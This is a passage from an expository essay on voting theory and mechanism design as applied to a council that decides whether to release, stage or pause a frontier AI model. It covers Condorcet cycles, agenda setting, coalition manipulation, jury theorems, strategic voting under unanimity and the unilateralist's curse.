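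Yonta Mekuko and colleagues prove that Condorcet rules are monotonic when restricted to profiles that have a Condorcet winner. An option that beats every rival still does so after members change their rankings, provided no member moves a rival above it. Such a rule also meets the no-veto-power condition, since an option that all members but one rank first is the Condorcet winner. Maskin's theorem then guarantees that some procedure fully implements the rule. The median vote does not fully implement it, because a unanimous vote for the wrong option is still an equilibrium, as it is with two options.

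Preferences can prevent cycles without being single-peaked. In a three-way cycle, every option is somebody's second choice, so there can be no cycle if every member ranks a particular one of the three options either first or last. Publishing the weights might divide a council in this way. Dasgupta and Maskin show that whenever the possible rankings cannot form a cycle, majority rule is strategy-proof even against groups. If every member of a group prefers another option to the winner, the majority that prefers the winner to that option must lie entirely outside the group, and its votes do not change.

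The basic result assumes that members can submit only permitted rankings. If they can submit any ranking, they may create a cycle on purpose. In the plurality example, suppose that members submit full rankings, the Condorcet winner wins, and a cycle leads to an even lottery among the options in it. Honest rankings produce a staged release. If the evaluator falsely ranks a staged release last, release beats it by three votes to two, and all three options form a cycle. The evaluator then has an equal chance of getting its first, second or third choice, instead of getting its second choice for certain.

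Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the risk of a worse result deters such lies, but whether it does depends on how much the evaluator values each option. If a pause is worth 10 to it, a staged release 2 and a release 0, the lottery is worth 4 on average, twice as much as the honest result. The median vote prevents this particular lie because voters name only their favourites.

### Do release options really lie on one scale?

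Ranking the options by caution seems plausible if they differ only in how many people get access. A pause, a release to a hundred testers, a release to a thousand companies and a release to the general public have an obvious order, and most members who worry about a wide release should worry less about a narrow one.

But release options can differ in their safeguards as well as in who gets access. Suppose one option gives a few companies the model without safeguards, and another gives everyone a version with strict safeguards. A member who fears misuse by the public may consider the first option safer, while a member who fears concentrated power may think the opposite. Single-peaked preferences require all members to place the options in the same order along a scale, even if their favourites differ.

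A member may also rank the compromise last. The consumer group in the cycle ranks a staged release last because it objects to unequal access, not because it has misjudged the risk. Only its ranking, out of the five, does not fit the scale, and that is enough to create the cycle.

It is also enough to make the median vote open to manipulation. In that council, the members' true favourites are release, release, staged, staged and pause, so a staged release wins. If the consumer group names release instead of a pause, the median becomes release, which the group prefers to a staged release. Conitzer and Walsh warn that rejecting ballots that do not fit the scale would not help, because it would force voters whose preferences do not fit to misreport them.

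A designer could split the decision so that the options in each vote are more likely to fall on a single scale. For example, the council might first settle which safeguards any release must have and then vote on how many people get access. But a member's view on access may depend on the safeguards, and somebody must decide which question comes first.

### Who sets the agenda

Committees often deal with several options by voting on two at a time, with the winner facing the next option. In the five-member cycle, this always produces a result, but the order of the votes determines which one:

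| Option left until last | Result if members vote honestly | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| pause | pause | staged |
| release | release | pause |
| staged | staged | release |

If a pause is voted on last, release beats a staged release by three votes to two in the first vote and then loses to the pause by the same margin. A chair who wants a pause can therefore get one by putting it last, and a chair who wants release can get it the same way.

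Members who anticipate the final vote will vote differently. They know that a pause would beat release in the final but lose to a staged release, so a vote for release in the opening round is effectively a vote for a pause. Four of the five members prefer a staged release to a pause, so they vote for the staged release in the opening round. Even the developer, whose favourite is release, does this. The staged release then wins the final. When members look ahead, the chair needs a different order to get a given result, but some order still produces each of the three results.

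*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2023) examines whether members who know little about each other would regret voting honestly. A member has reason for regret if it can tell, from only its own ballot and the winner, that another ballot could never have done worse and might have done better. The developer is in this position when a pause comes last and wins. It already has its worst result, so ranking a staged release first could not have hurt it and might have helped. The paper shows that these pairwise sequences do not rule out such regret in general, and neither do six well-known Condorcet rules.

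If there is a Condorcet winner, the order of the votes does not matter, because that option beats every other option in a pairwise vote. But the chair may still be able to keep it off the ballot. In the plurality example, a staged release would beat both alternatives, but a council that votes only on release or a pause will choose a pause by three votes to two. A secure procedure must therefore fix the voting order and let members add options.

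### What a coalition can do

Members of a small council can also coordinate their votes. *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, dated November 2026, studies groups whose members know one another's preferences but not how voters outside the group will vote. If such a group agrees on a false report, the manipulation is obvious when honest voting could lead to a result that every member considers worse than anything the false report could produce. It is also obvious when the false report could lead to a result that every member prefers to anything honest voting could produce.

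The main theorem covers every rule that must pick an option when more than half the members rank it first, including plurality and all Condorcet rules. Under any such rule with at least three members and at least three options, some group has an obvious manipulation in some situation, except when there are exactly four members and three options.

The five-member cycle shows why. Suppose the rule picks release when everyone ranks the options honestly. The evaluator, the laboratory and the consumer group all prefer a pause to release. If all three rank a pause first, they form a majority and a pause is certain. If the rule picks something else, another majority can force an option it prefers in the same way.

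For an odd number of members, the smallest group that can be sure of changing the result is a bare majority, which is three on the council. A smaller group can't be sure, because the other members are a majority and could still produce any result. The theorem shows that a decision made during a cycle is unstable, but not that a minority of insiders can take over the council. If three members agree on a pause, two of them could still make a deal with the developer and the customer, because those four all prefer a staged release to a pause.

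With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. In the exceptional case of a body with four members, this rule resists every group. It also picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, but only for a body of that size.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* also examines variants of the median vote that add fixed ballots to the members' own. Its formula implies a rule for the council of five that adds one fixed ballot for release, two for a staged release and one for a pause, then takes the median of all nine ballots. Under this rule, release or a pause wins only if at least four members vote for it. Otherwise the result is a staged release.

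No group of three or fewer has an obvious manipulation under this rule, whatever the members' rankings, while the ordinary median protects only against groups of two. This rule is also strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. But it is strongly biased towards the middle option, which would be hard to justify if a staged release could cause irreversible harm.

### Letting members propose

In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) removes the chair's control over the agenda by making each member choose between proposing an option and voting. If only one member proposes, the council adopts that proposal without a vote. If two or more do, a random draw picks two proposals, and the members who did not propose vote between them. If nobody proposes, the council adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen member.

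Suppose the council must decide what share of applicants gets access to a model. The consumer group wants 0%, the evaluator 10%, the laboratory 30%, the customer 80% and the developer 100%. Gersbach shows that with an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. In this equilibrium, the laboratory proposes 30% and the council adopts it.

The developer would like more, but it must give up its vote to make a proposal. That leaves the consumer group, the evaluator and the customer to decide, and the evaluator has the middle position. To beat 30%, the developer would have to propose something closer to 10%, which it likes even less. A member who wants less has the same problem in reverse, because losing its vote moves the balance among the remaining voters towards wider access.

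An even number of members can allow other equilibria. In Gersbach's example, four members have favourites at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extreme members propose their own favourites, the two moderates split their votes and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. None of the four can do better by changing its choice alone. Gersbach suggests adding an automated voter to make the number odd and holding a series of elimination votes when there are several proposals. Under some technical assumptions, the median member's proposal is then the only equilibrium.

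The procedure works only if the options lie on one scale and members know where the others stand on it. It also lets a single member's proposal take effect without a vote. In theory the others accept this because they cannot improve on the result, but a council might struggle to explain to the public why nobody voted on releasing a frontier model. Gersbach knows of no existing body that uses the procedure, although some parliaments have members who may propose measures but not vote on them.

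## When members do not know each other's preferences

Like Gersbach's procedure, some of the two-option procedures assume complete information, so they work only if members know what the others want. With two options, each council member must know for certain which of 16 possible combinations of preferences the other four hold. With three options, there are 1,296 combinations. Each member must also know that the others have the same knowledge, that the others know this too, and so on.

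Serrano considers the assumption important for some small groups, such as a home owner and a contractor who both know what happened during a renovation. The council is also small, but its members cannot observe each other's motives. The developer may publicly argue for release but privately welcome a pause because a better model is nearly ready. The evaluator's delegate answers to a ministry that may change its instructions the night before the vote. The business customer may express doubts about the model only to negotiate a lower price.

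Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, call exact knowledge of other voters' preferences "definitely unrealistic in many contexts". Voters without exact knowledge may still vote dishonestly when there are three or more options, because a little information may be enough for them to gain from a false ranking.

### How much each procedure relies on it

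An ordinary majority vote between two options requires no such knowledge, because it is strategy-proof.

The wrong equilibria remain even when members do not know each other's preferences. Suppose all five members plan to vote for release whatever they prefer. Each can predict the others' votes without knowing how many want a pause. No member can change the result by voting differently, so the plan is an equilibrium. Voting honestly becomes strictly better only when members are unsure how the others will vote, and not knowing the others' preferences makes them unsure only if votes depend on preferences.

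Maskin's mechanism relies most heavily on complete information, because each member must list what all five want. Suppose members fill in their lists honestly but are right about each of the others only 90% of the time, independently. Each list contains four guesses, so it is entirely correct 66% of the time. At least four of the five lists are correct only 44% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, the council ends up in the contest to write the highest number. Even with 99% accuracy, that would happen about once in 70 decisions.

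In bloc formation, members need to know each other's preferences to choose whom to nominate, but not to vote. Kirneva and Nuñez show that a member never does worse by voting honestly, whatever nominations it makes. But if members have no idea who their allies are, they can only nominate at random. Members 1, 2 and 3 would then form a bloc once in 216 attempts, and the lottery would usually decide. The chance of a pause would be about 60%, whereas an ordinary vote with the same honest ballots would make a pause certain.

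### Random confirmation without complete information

Kirneva and Nuñez give a separate proof that random confirmation works when members do not know each other's preferences. It uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which members do what is best for them at every stage given their beliefs, and update those beliefs as they see what others do. The proof assumes that each member regards the others' preferences as independent, with the same odds for each. A shortened version for the council has three steps.

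1. *Confirmation.* If nobody has yet said yes, the last member drawn decides between the winner and the lottery, so it answers honestly. An earlier member also answers honestly unless it is certain that somebody after it will say yes, and in that case its answer makes no difference. The winner therefore stands whenever at least one of the members drawn likes it.
2. *When a vote makes no difference.* Suppose that member 1 wants a pause. Voting for a pause never hurts it, and strictly helps unless the majority's preferred option already has at least three of the other four votes. Member 1 would therefore be willing to vote for release only if the others got the right result without its help in every case it thinks possible.
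3. *Why the others cannot always manage alone.* If exactly two of the other four want a pause, member 1 makes three, so at least three of the four would have to vote for a pause. Now suppose that one of those two wants release instead. The majority then wants release, so at least three of the four would have to vote for release. But members know only their own preferences when they vote, so only one ballot can differ between the two cases. One ballot cannot turn three votes for a pause into three for release.

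Member 1 therefore votes honestly, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else.

Kirneva and Nuñez then replace the assumption of independence with two weaker conditions:

- Each member thinks it possible that the others are evenly split, which on the council means two against two.
- Whatever a member wants, it thinks it possible that everyone in any given group of other members wants the opposite.

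Because an even split is possible, an honest vote has some chance of being decisive. Under the other condition, a member drawn for confirmation cannot be sure that somebody later will confirm the winner.

### A bloc that everyone can predict

A real council could easily violate these conditions. Suppose members 4 and 5 hold industry seats that always favour release, and everybody knows it. Member 4 is then certain that member 5 does not want a pause, which violates the condition about groups. Each member still thinks the other four could split evenly. If member 3 were also known to always favour release, member 1 could rule out an even split, because at least three of the other four would want release.

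The conditions are sufficient for the result but not necessary. Suppose that release sometimes won even though members 1, 2 and 3 wanted a pause. At least one of the three must then have voted for release. That member may not know that it is in a majority, but it thinks it possible. Switching to pause would help in that case and would not hurt in any other, so the original votes were not an equilibrium. This argument requires only a working confirmation stage, and that stage works as long as no member is certain of something false.

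A predictable bloc weakens the incentive to vote honestly. Suppose member 1 wants a pause and expects everyone else to vote for release whatever they prefer. If each of the other four is equally likely to want either option, switching to an honest vote gives a pause a 4% chance. If members 4 and 5 are known to support release, a pause is possible only if the draw picks members 1, 2 and 3, and members 2 and 3 both want a pause. The chance then falls to 0.5%, so a favour from the developer would outweigh it if the favour were worth more than a 200th as much to member 1 as a pause.

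### Slight doubts about preferences

Members may know each other well enough for complete information to be nearly true. Whether that is enough depends on the rule. In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Chung and Ely (2003) assumed that members play a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy. Under that assumption, almost any social choice rule can be fully implemented when information is complete. Chung and Ely asked which rules could still be fully implemented if members had slight doubts about preferences.

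Their opening example has two players and three options, and it fits a developer and an evaluator. The developer always ranks release first, a staged release second and a pause last. The evaluator always ranks a staged release first. If the test results are worrying it prefers a pause to release, and if they are reassuring it prefers release to a pause. The rule prescribes a staged release in the worrying case and release in the reassuring one. Each player picks one of two messages:

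| | Evaluator says A | Evaluator says B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer says A | staged | staged |
| Developer says B | pause | release |

In the reassuring case, message A is dominated for the evaluator, because B gives the same result if the developer says A and a better one if the developer says B. The evaluator therefore says B, the developer also says B, and the model is released, as the rule requires.

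Now suppose the evaluator is only 99% sure the results are reassuring, while the developer knows for certain. The developer might say B only when the results are worrying, and then the evaluator would be glad to have said A. Message A is therefore no longer dominated. Both saying A, whether the results are reassuring or worrying, is an equilibrium, and it produces a staged release when the rule prescribes release. This happens however small the evaluator's doubt is.

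Chung and Ely prove that no redesign can avoid this problem if the rule is not Maskin monotonic and members are never indifferent between options. The rule in the example is not monotonic because it stops choosing a staged release when the case changes from worrying to reassuring, even though a staged release drops in no member's ranking. Majority rule between two options is monotonic, so the result does not rule it out.

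Passing this test does not make every procedure for majority rule safe. Suppose that members 1, 2 and 3 want a pause, but each allows a 1% chance that it has misread the evidence and would be better off with release. For each of them, the other members might split evenly only when it has misread the evidence, and voting for release would then be better for that member. However unlikely this is, voting for release is no longer dominated, so the unanimous vote for release is once again an equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy.

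The problem arises only when members are unsure of their own preferences. Chung and Ely show that if each member is certain of its own preference and unsure only about the others', dominated strategies stay dominated. The usual defence of the ordinary vote therefore still holds when members keep their commercial plans secret, but it fails when they are unsure what they would want if they knew more about the model.

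Chung and Ely also give a positive result for three or more members, but it does not cover the council's two-option vote. The result requires every member to like some option less than the right one, so that the procedure can punish false reports. When a pause is right, members 4 and 5 already get their worst option. A fine could provide the missing punishment, but the procedure would still use an integer game.

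### Slight doubts in procedures with stages

Procedures with several stages can also implement rules that are not monotonic, because each member can predict how the others will respond later. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows how easily these predictions fail, using a version of Moore and Repullo's design for a sale between two people.

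A good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the aim is for the buyer to pay its true value. The buyer announces a value and pays that amount, unless the announcement is 10 and the seller challenges it. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

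With complete information, the buyer loses by lying. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer gains 8 by accepting the offer and only 7 on average by refusing, so it accepts. The seller then receives 15 instead of 10, so it has reason to challenge. The buyer ends up losing 1, when it would have broken even by telling the truth. If the good is really worth 10, the seller does not challenge, because the buyer would refuse the offer.

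Now suppose each side sees a signal of the good's value that is almost always right, and the buyer's signal is more reliable than the seller's. The seller sees a high value, but the buyer announces a low one. If the seller expects buyers to be honest, it concludes that its own signal was wrong and does not challenge. The buyer can therefore lie without being challenged and gain 4. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that no equilibrium comes close to honest reporting, even if the signals are almost perfect.

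Novikov reports their general result that if the rule is not monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt creates a wrong equilibrium. Under such a rule, the messages that produce an outcome can still be a Nash equilibrium when that outcome is no longer right. Only members' predictions about later stages rule out that equilibrium, and a little doubt allows members to make different predictions.

A council choosing between two options does not face this general problem, but a council using a Condorcet rule to choose among release, staged release and a pause could. Adding stages to the voting procedure would therefore not be a reliable way around Maskin's theorem.

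Even when a rule is monotonic, small doubts can make a particular procedure for implementing it fail. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show that in the general Moore–Repullo design, such doubts can prevent both sides from reporting almost honestly, whatever the rule. Random confirmation therefore needs its own proof that it works when members are uncertain, which Kirneva and Nuñez provide.

A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), replies that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. The restriction seems reasonable for the council. But honest reporting still fails in the sale, because the buyer already has the better information about what the good is worth to it.

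### Staged procedures in the laboratory

Honest reporting also failed in the laboratory test by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues when both sides knew what the good was worth, so incomplete information cannot be the whole problem.

The example gives another reason for caution. A buyer who has just paid a fine of 9 can retaliate by refusing the offer, which costs the buyer only 1 but costs the seller 17. A seller who knows that the good is worth 14 should therefore challenge a lie only if it is at least 71% sure that the buyer will not retaliate. A buyer who expects the seller to be cautious has good reason to lie.

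Random confirmation involves no fines and doesn't require any member to provoke another, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about it. Council members might still say yes to a result they dislike, for example to end a long meeting or to avoid a lottery over a dangerous model.

### Bayesian implementation

When members have private information, the general theory uses Bayesian Nash equilibrium instead of Nash equilibrium. Each member has a type and beliefs about the others' types. On the council, a member's type is whether it wants a pause or release. A strategy specifies a message for each type. The strategies are in equilibrium if, for every type a member could have, its message gives it the best result on average, given its beliefs and the others' strategies. Full implementation still requires every equilibrium to give the prescribed outcome.

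Serrano describes two conditions that a rule must meet. One is *incentive compatibility*, which means that no member can gain by reporting a false type if everyone else reports truthfully. Majority rule between two options meets this condition whatever members believe, because it is strategy-proof.

*Bayesian monotonicity* deals with lies that members might all tell together. If a set of lies would produce a wrong result, some type of some member must be able to propose an alternative that it prefers when the others are lying. No type of that member may prefer the alternative when the others are honest, or it would undermine honest reporting.

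Suppose everyone on the council claims to want release. A member who really wants a pause could propose a small chance of a pause whenever all the reports are for release. The proposal helps that member if the others are lying. If the others are honest, the member could use the proposal only by falsely claiming to want release, and would lose its decisive vote whenever the others split evenly. If an even split is possible, the designer can make the chance of a pause small enough that the member would do worse by lying. The lottery in random confirmation discourages false unanimity in a similar way.

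Serrano proves that the two conditions are enough in exchange economies, where members trade goods, but the proof does not cover voting. A designer who is willing to get the right result with a probability just below one usually needs only incentive compatibility. For the council, that would mean accepting a small chance of releasing a model that most members want to pause.

### Procedures that members can learn to play

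Members might reach the right result by trial and error, without knowing each other's preferences or working out an equilibrium. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) designed a mechanism for players who follow a rule called regret matching. After each round, players consider how much better they would have done by sending a different message in the past, and they become more likely to switch to messages that would have done better.

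Hart and Mas-Colell showed that this behaviour leads to correlated equilibria over time. In a correlated equilibrium, players' choices may be linked, but no player can gain by departing from its part in the pattern. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who relies on this kind of learning has more outcomes to check. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a rule is Maskin monotonic, their mechanism gives the right outcome in every correlated equilibrium. In their simulations of a buyer and a seller, players who knew nothing about each other's preferences converged on the right outcome. The mechanism has no integer game and can work with only two members, so it might suit a developer and a regulator.

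The ordinary majority vote offers no such guarantee. If the council votes unanimously for release, members 1, 2 and 3 have nothing to regret, so regret matching would not change their votes. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a related finding by Cabrales and Ponti that gradual adjustment can lead to the wrong equilibrium when a mechanism relies on people giving up weakly dominated strategies.

Not knowing each other's payoffs may even help people learn. In the repeated experiments that Maskin and Sjostrom mention, players without this knowledge seemed more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom suggest that an opponent whose aims are unknown may be too hard to manipulate.

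The mechanism that Banerjee and colleagues propose would be difficult to use for AI releases. It relies on fines of more than twice the most that any member could gain or lose from the decision. Nobody pays them in equilibrium, but members who are still learning might. A developer with $100 million at stake could face a fine of more than $200 million for an early mistake. Learning also requires many rounds of the same game with the same preferences, but a council may review only a few frontier models a year, and its members' preferences may differ each time.

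## When members disagree about whether the model is safe

A member who would release a safe model and pause a dangerous one has no fixed preference between releasing and pausing. Its preference depends on whether the model is safe, which nobody on the council knows for certain, so its vote reflects its belief about the model as well as its aim.

The council's vote of three to two for a pause could come from either kind of disagreement. Perhaps members 1, 2 and 3 would oppose release whatever the tests showed, and members 4 and 5 would support it whatever they showed. The vote then counts aims, and more testing would not change a single ballot. But perhaps all five would release a safe model and pause a dangerous one, and they merely read the tests differently. In that case they already agree on what they want, and the council's task is to get the facts right. (One way to tell the two apart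 is to ask each member, before the tests are run, which results would change its vote.)

The standard for a good decision also has to change. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, use the "informed majority decision", the option that more than half the members would choose if they knew the truth. A procedure can count every ballot correctly and still fail to select that option.

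### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 essay also contains the classic argument for deciding questions of fact by majority. Suppose that each of the five members judges correctly 70% of the time whether a model is safe, that their errors are independent, and that each votes for what its own evidence suggests. The majority is right if at least three members are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

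The council is right 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. With fifteen such members, it would be right 95% of the time. *Committee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) states the general theorem that the chance of a mistake tends to zero as the committee grows.

Members do not all have to be equally good. In the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note that it is enough for average accuracy to be above 50%, and that majorities can tolerate some correlation between votes. But they cannot tolerate much if it comes from a single source. Suppose that some members have no evidence except the developer's own tests, which are also right 70% of the time:

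| Members who rely on the developer's tests | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| none or one | 84% |
| two | 78% |
| three or more | 70% |

Once three of the five members follow the same tests, they form a majority and the other two never affect the result. The council's decision then reflects a single opinion, and it is no better than the one the developer would have made alone.

The theorem also implies that majority voting makes a group less accurate when its members are more likely to be wrong than right. If the usual tests give misleading results for a new kind of danger, so that each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, tested this in the laboratory with groups of five. Majority voting helped when most members were more likely to be right than wrong, but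 it produced worse choices than individuals made alone when most were biased.

Morton and colleagues also told some groups how an earlier group had voted on the same question. In their model, a member should ignore their own evidence if the earlier group went the other way by more than one vote. So if one country's council approved an AI model by four to one, a second country's council that saw the vote would approve it too, and its approval would add no information. In the experiment, learning which option was popular helped groups whose members were mostly right but could hurt the others. Telling groups how often similar groups had been wrong did not reliably correct the bias, though the researchers had expected it to.

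### Votes needed when everyone reports honestly

Honest voting now means voting for release if one's own evidence suggests that the model is safe, and for a pause otherwise. With five independent members who are each right 70% of the time, the number of votes required for release trades one kind of mistake against the other:

| Votes needed for release | Unsafe model released | Safe model released |
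|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17% |

Unanimity almost eliminates dangerous releases, but it also blocks five out of six safe models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to pause a safe one. But these figures are based on members voting the same way under all three rules.

### Why members might vote against their own evidence

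An ordinary majority vote is strategy-proof when members have fixed preferences, but not when what they want depends on the facts, as Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. Honest voting is not in general a Nash equilibrium in their model, even though everyone shares the same aim.

The reason is that a ballot matters only when it is pivotal, and being pivotal says something about what the other members have seen. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone looks at it, and that the other four members vote honestly. If release needs five votes, member 1 is pivotal only when all four of the others vote for release, which means that all four saw reassuring evidence. Member 1 should vote as if it knew that:

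| Votes needed for release | Other members' votes when member 1 is pivotal | Chance the model is safe if member 1's evidence is reassuring | Chance if it is worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 for release, 2 for a pause | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 3 for release, 1 for a pause | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 4 for release | 99% | 93% |

Honest voting is an equilibrium under a given rule only if the probability of safety that members require falls between the last two figures in that rule's row of the table. If members would release a model that is more than 50% likely to be safe, they vote honestly under simple majority. If they require 80%, because a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful pause, honest voting fails under simple majority, since even a member with reassuring evidence puts the chance of safety at only 70% and votes for a pause. Honest voting is then an equilibrium under the four-vote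 rule, which the earlier formula also recommended for members this accurate. When members agree on the stakes and are equally accurate, the rule that works best if everyone votes honestly also gives no member a reason to vote otherwise.

Simple majority can fail even when the two mistakes are equally bad, if the evidence is more reliable in one state of the world than in the other. Deng and colleagues give an example in which it points the right way 90% of the time in one state and 60% in the other. For an AI model, this could mean that a member's tests pass a safe model 90% of the time but also pass an unsafe one 40% of the time. An even split among the other four members is then about seven times as likely if the model is unsafe, because a safe model would usually have passed more of their tests. So a member whose vote decides the outcome, and whose own tests were reassuring, should still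 think the model only 24% likely to be safe and vote for a pause.

### Unanimity with strategic voters

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in 1998, in *Convicting the Innocent*, and found that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people than a majority vote would. Similarly, requiring unanimity to release a model can lead to more dangerous models being released.

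Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad and release needs all five votes. If the others vote honestly, a member with worrying evidence should vote for release, because that vote changes the outcome only when the other four members vote for release, and the model is then 93% likely to be safe. But if everyone always voted for release for this reason, the other votes would carry no information, and members should follow their own evidence. In equilibrium, members with reassuring evidence vote for release, and members with worrying evidence do so 58% of the time. At that rate, a member with worrying evidence is indifferent between voting for and against release.

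Unanimity then releases 18% of unsafe models and 51% of safe ones. Simple majority, under which these members would vote honestly, releases 16% of unsafe models and 84% of safe ones, so unanimity is worse in both respects. Adding members does not improve unanimity. With fifteen members, it would release 21% of unsafe models, while simple majority would release only 5%.

If members demand an 80% chance of safety, unanimity looks less bad but is still not the best rule. It releases 1.5% of unsafe models and 25% of safe ones, while the four-vote rule releases 3% and 53%. If a wrongful release counts as a loss of 4 and a wrongful pause as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.41 under unanimity and 0.30 under the four-vote rule.

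All this assumes that members vote without talking first. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) points out that real juries deliberate and can end in a mistrial. If either feature is added to the voting model, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. For a council, the simplest form of deliberation is a non-binding first vote. If all five members report their evidence truthfully and have the same standards, they will reach the same conclusion, so the number of votes required hardly matters.

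Laslier and Weibull show that this remedy can fail when members' standards differ too much. If a consumer group wants near certainty that the model is safe and a developer is content with a 50% chance, the group may conceal reassuring evidence in the first vote because that evidence could lead the developer to vote for release. Even when members have similar standards, there are equilibria in which the first vote conveys no information.

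They offer two other remedies. The first is to add a little randomness to majority rule. This makes honest voting the only equilibrium, for much the same reason that Kirneva and Nuñez's lottery does, because a member's vote then has some influence even when the others are not evenly split. The second is to publish each member's vote once the truth is known. If members care at all about being seen to have judged well, honest voting is again the only equilibrium in a large enough committee.

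Publishing votes would remove the protection that a secret ballot, discussed earlier, gives members who fear displeasing the developer. The choice depends on whether that fear influences members more than concern for their reputations. Concern for reputation could also lead members to vote for a pause too often. If the council releases a dangerous model, the harm will probably show who was wrong, but if it pauses a model, no one may ever learn whether the model was dangerous.

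### How committees behave in the laboratory

People sometimes vote strategically on questions of fact. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put participants in juries of three or six and varied the number of votes needed to convict. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many jurors voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

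*Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) found that members were much more honest when they could exchange messages before voting. Each member of a group of three received a clue that was right 60% of the time, sent a message to the other two, and then voted on whether the truth was red or blue. The experimenters paid a private bonus to anyone who voted for red, whatever the truth. In one version, the bonus was 15 and a correct group decision paid each member 35.

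The bonus is much like a favour from the developer in return for voting for release. With the larger bonus, theory predicts that a group deciding by majority will ignore its evidence and always choose red, because each member would rather collect the bonus and leave the others to get the decision right. Participants instead mostly told the truth and voted with the majority of the messages.

Breitmoser and Valasek found that participants knew the others were being truthful but greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would decide the result. They attribute this to overreaction, a tendency to read too much into the latest piece of evidence. The finding supports defenders of the ordinary vote, since it suggests that members may resist a modest inducement even when their votes rarely matter. But the inducement was small, and professional lobbyists might be better than students at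 working out when a vote is safe to sell.

### Members who want opposite things from the same facts

So far the members have shared an aim, but a rival developer with a seat might not share it. It might want a good model paused, because the model would take its customers, and a flawed one released, because the failure would ruin a competitor. Its preference depends on the same facts as the other members' preferences but is always the opposite of theirs.

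Deng and colleagues study this situation with two groups of voters. In their example, landlords and tenants vote on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. They allow members of a group to coordinate and look for strong equilibria, in which no set of voters can gain by changing their votes together.

Majority voting works if the larger group's share of the voters is above a certain threshold. Every such equilibrium, allowing for a small margin of error, then produces the informed majority decision with high probability. Below the threshold, no such equilibrium exists. Deng and colleagues also design a procedure whose threshold is never higher than this one and is sometimes lower. They prove that, under mild technical assumptions, no procedure works below that second threshold.

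The result is surprising because majority voting can handle either difficulty alone. A vote reveals which side is larger when opposed members know the facts, and a large electorate can pool its evidence when members are unsure of the facts but share an aim. The problem arises when the two difficulties are combined, because members must then pool evidence with people who want them to reach the wrong conclusion.

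For example, suppose that the larger group's members are right 70% of the time and vote honestly. If the model is unsafe, 30% of them vote for release by mistake. If everyone in the smaller group also votes for release, release wins unless the larger group has more than about 71% of the voters. A larger group with 60% of the voters would therefore lose.

The same thing happens on a small scale. If one of the council's five members always votes against its own evidence, the majority does what the other four want 73% of the time instead of 84%. With two such members, the figure falls to 58%, and the other three would do better if any one of them decided alone. Few members are likely to vote this way, but a designer who gives seats to competitors should not assume that they will help find the truth.

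### The unilateralist's curse

Without a council, each developer decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone is trying to do good. If several groups can take the same step, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them decides to go ahead, and that group is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

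Suppose that five developers could each publish the weights of a similar model. Publication has some true value to the world, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. When the true value is −1, each developer has a 16% chance of making the wrong choice, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is

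$$1 - (1-0.159)^5 \approx 0.58.$$

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among those able to act, whose result all of them respect. They find that the vote comes close to the best possible payoff. Their model implies these chances of publication:

| Who decides | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
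| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

The vote cuts harmful publications from 58% to 3% and blocks only 3% of the beneficial ones, because a majority follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. The last row shows the same problem in reverse. When everyone must agree, the most pessimistic member decides, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

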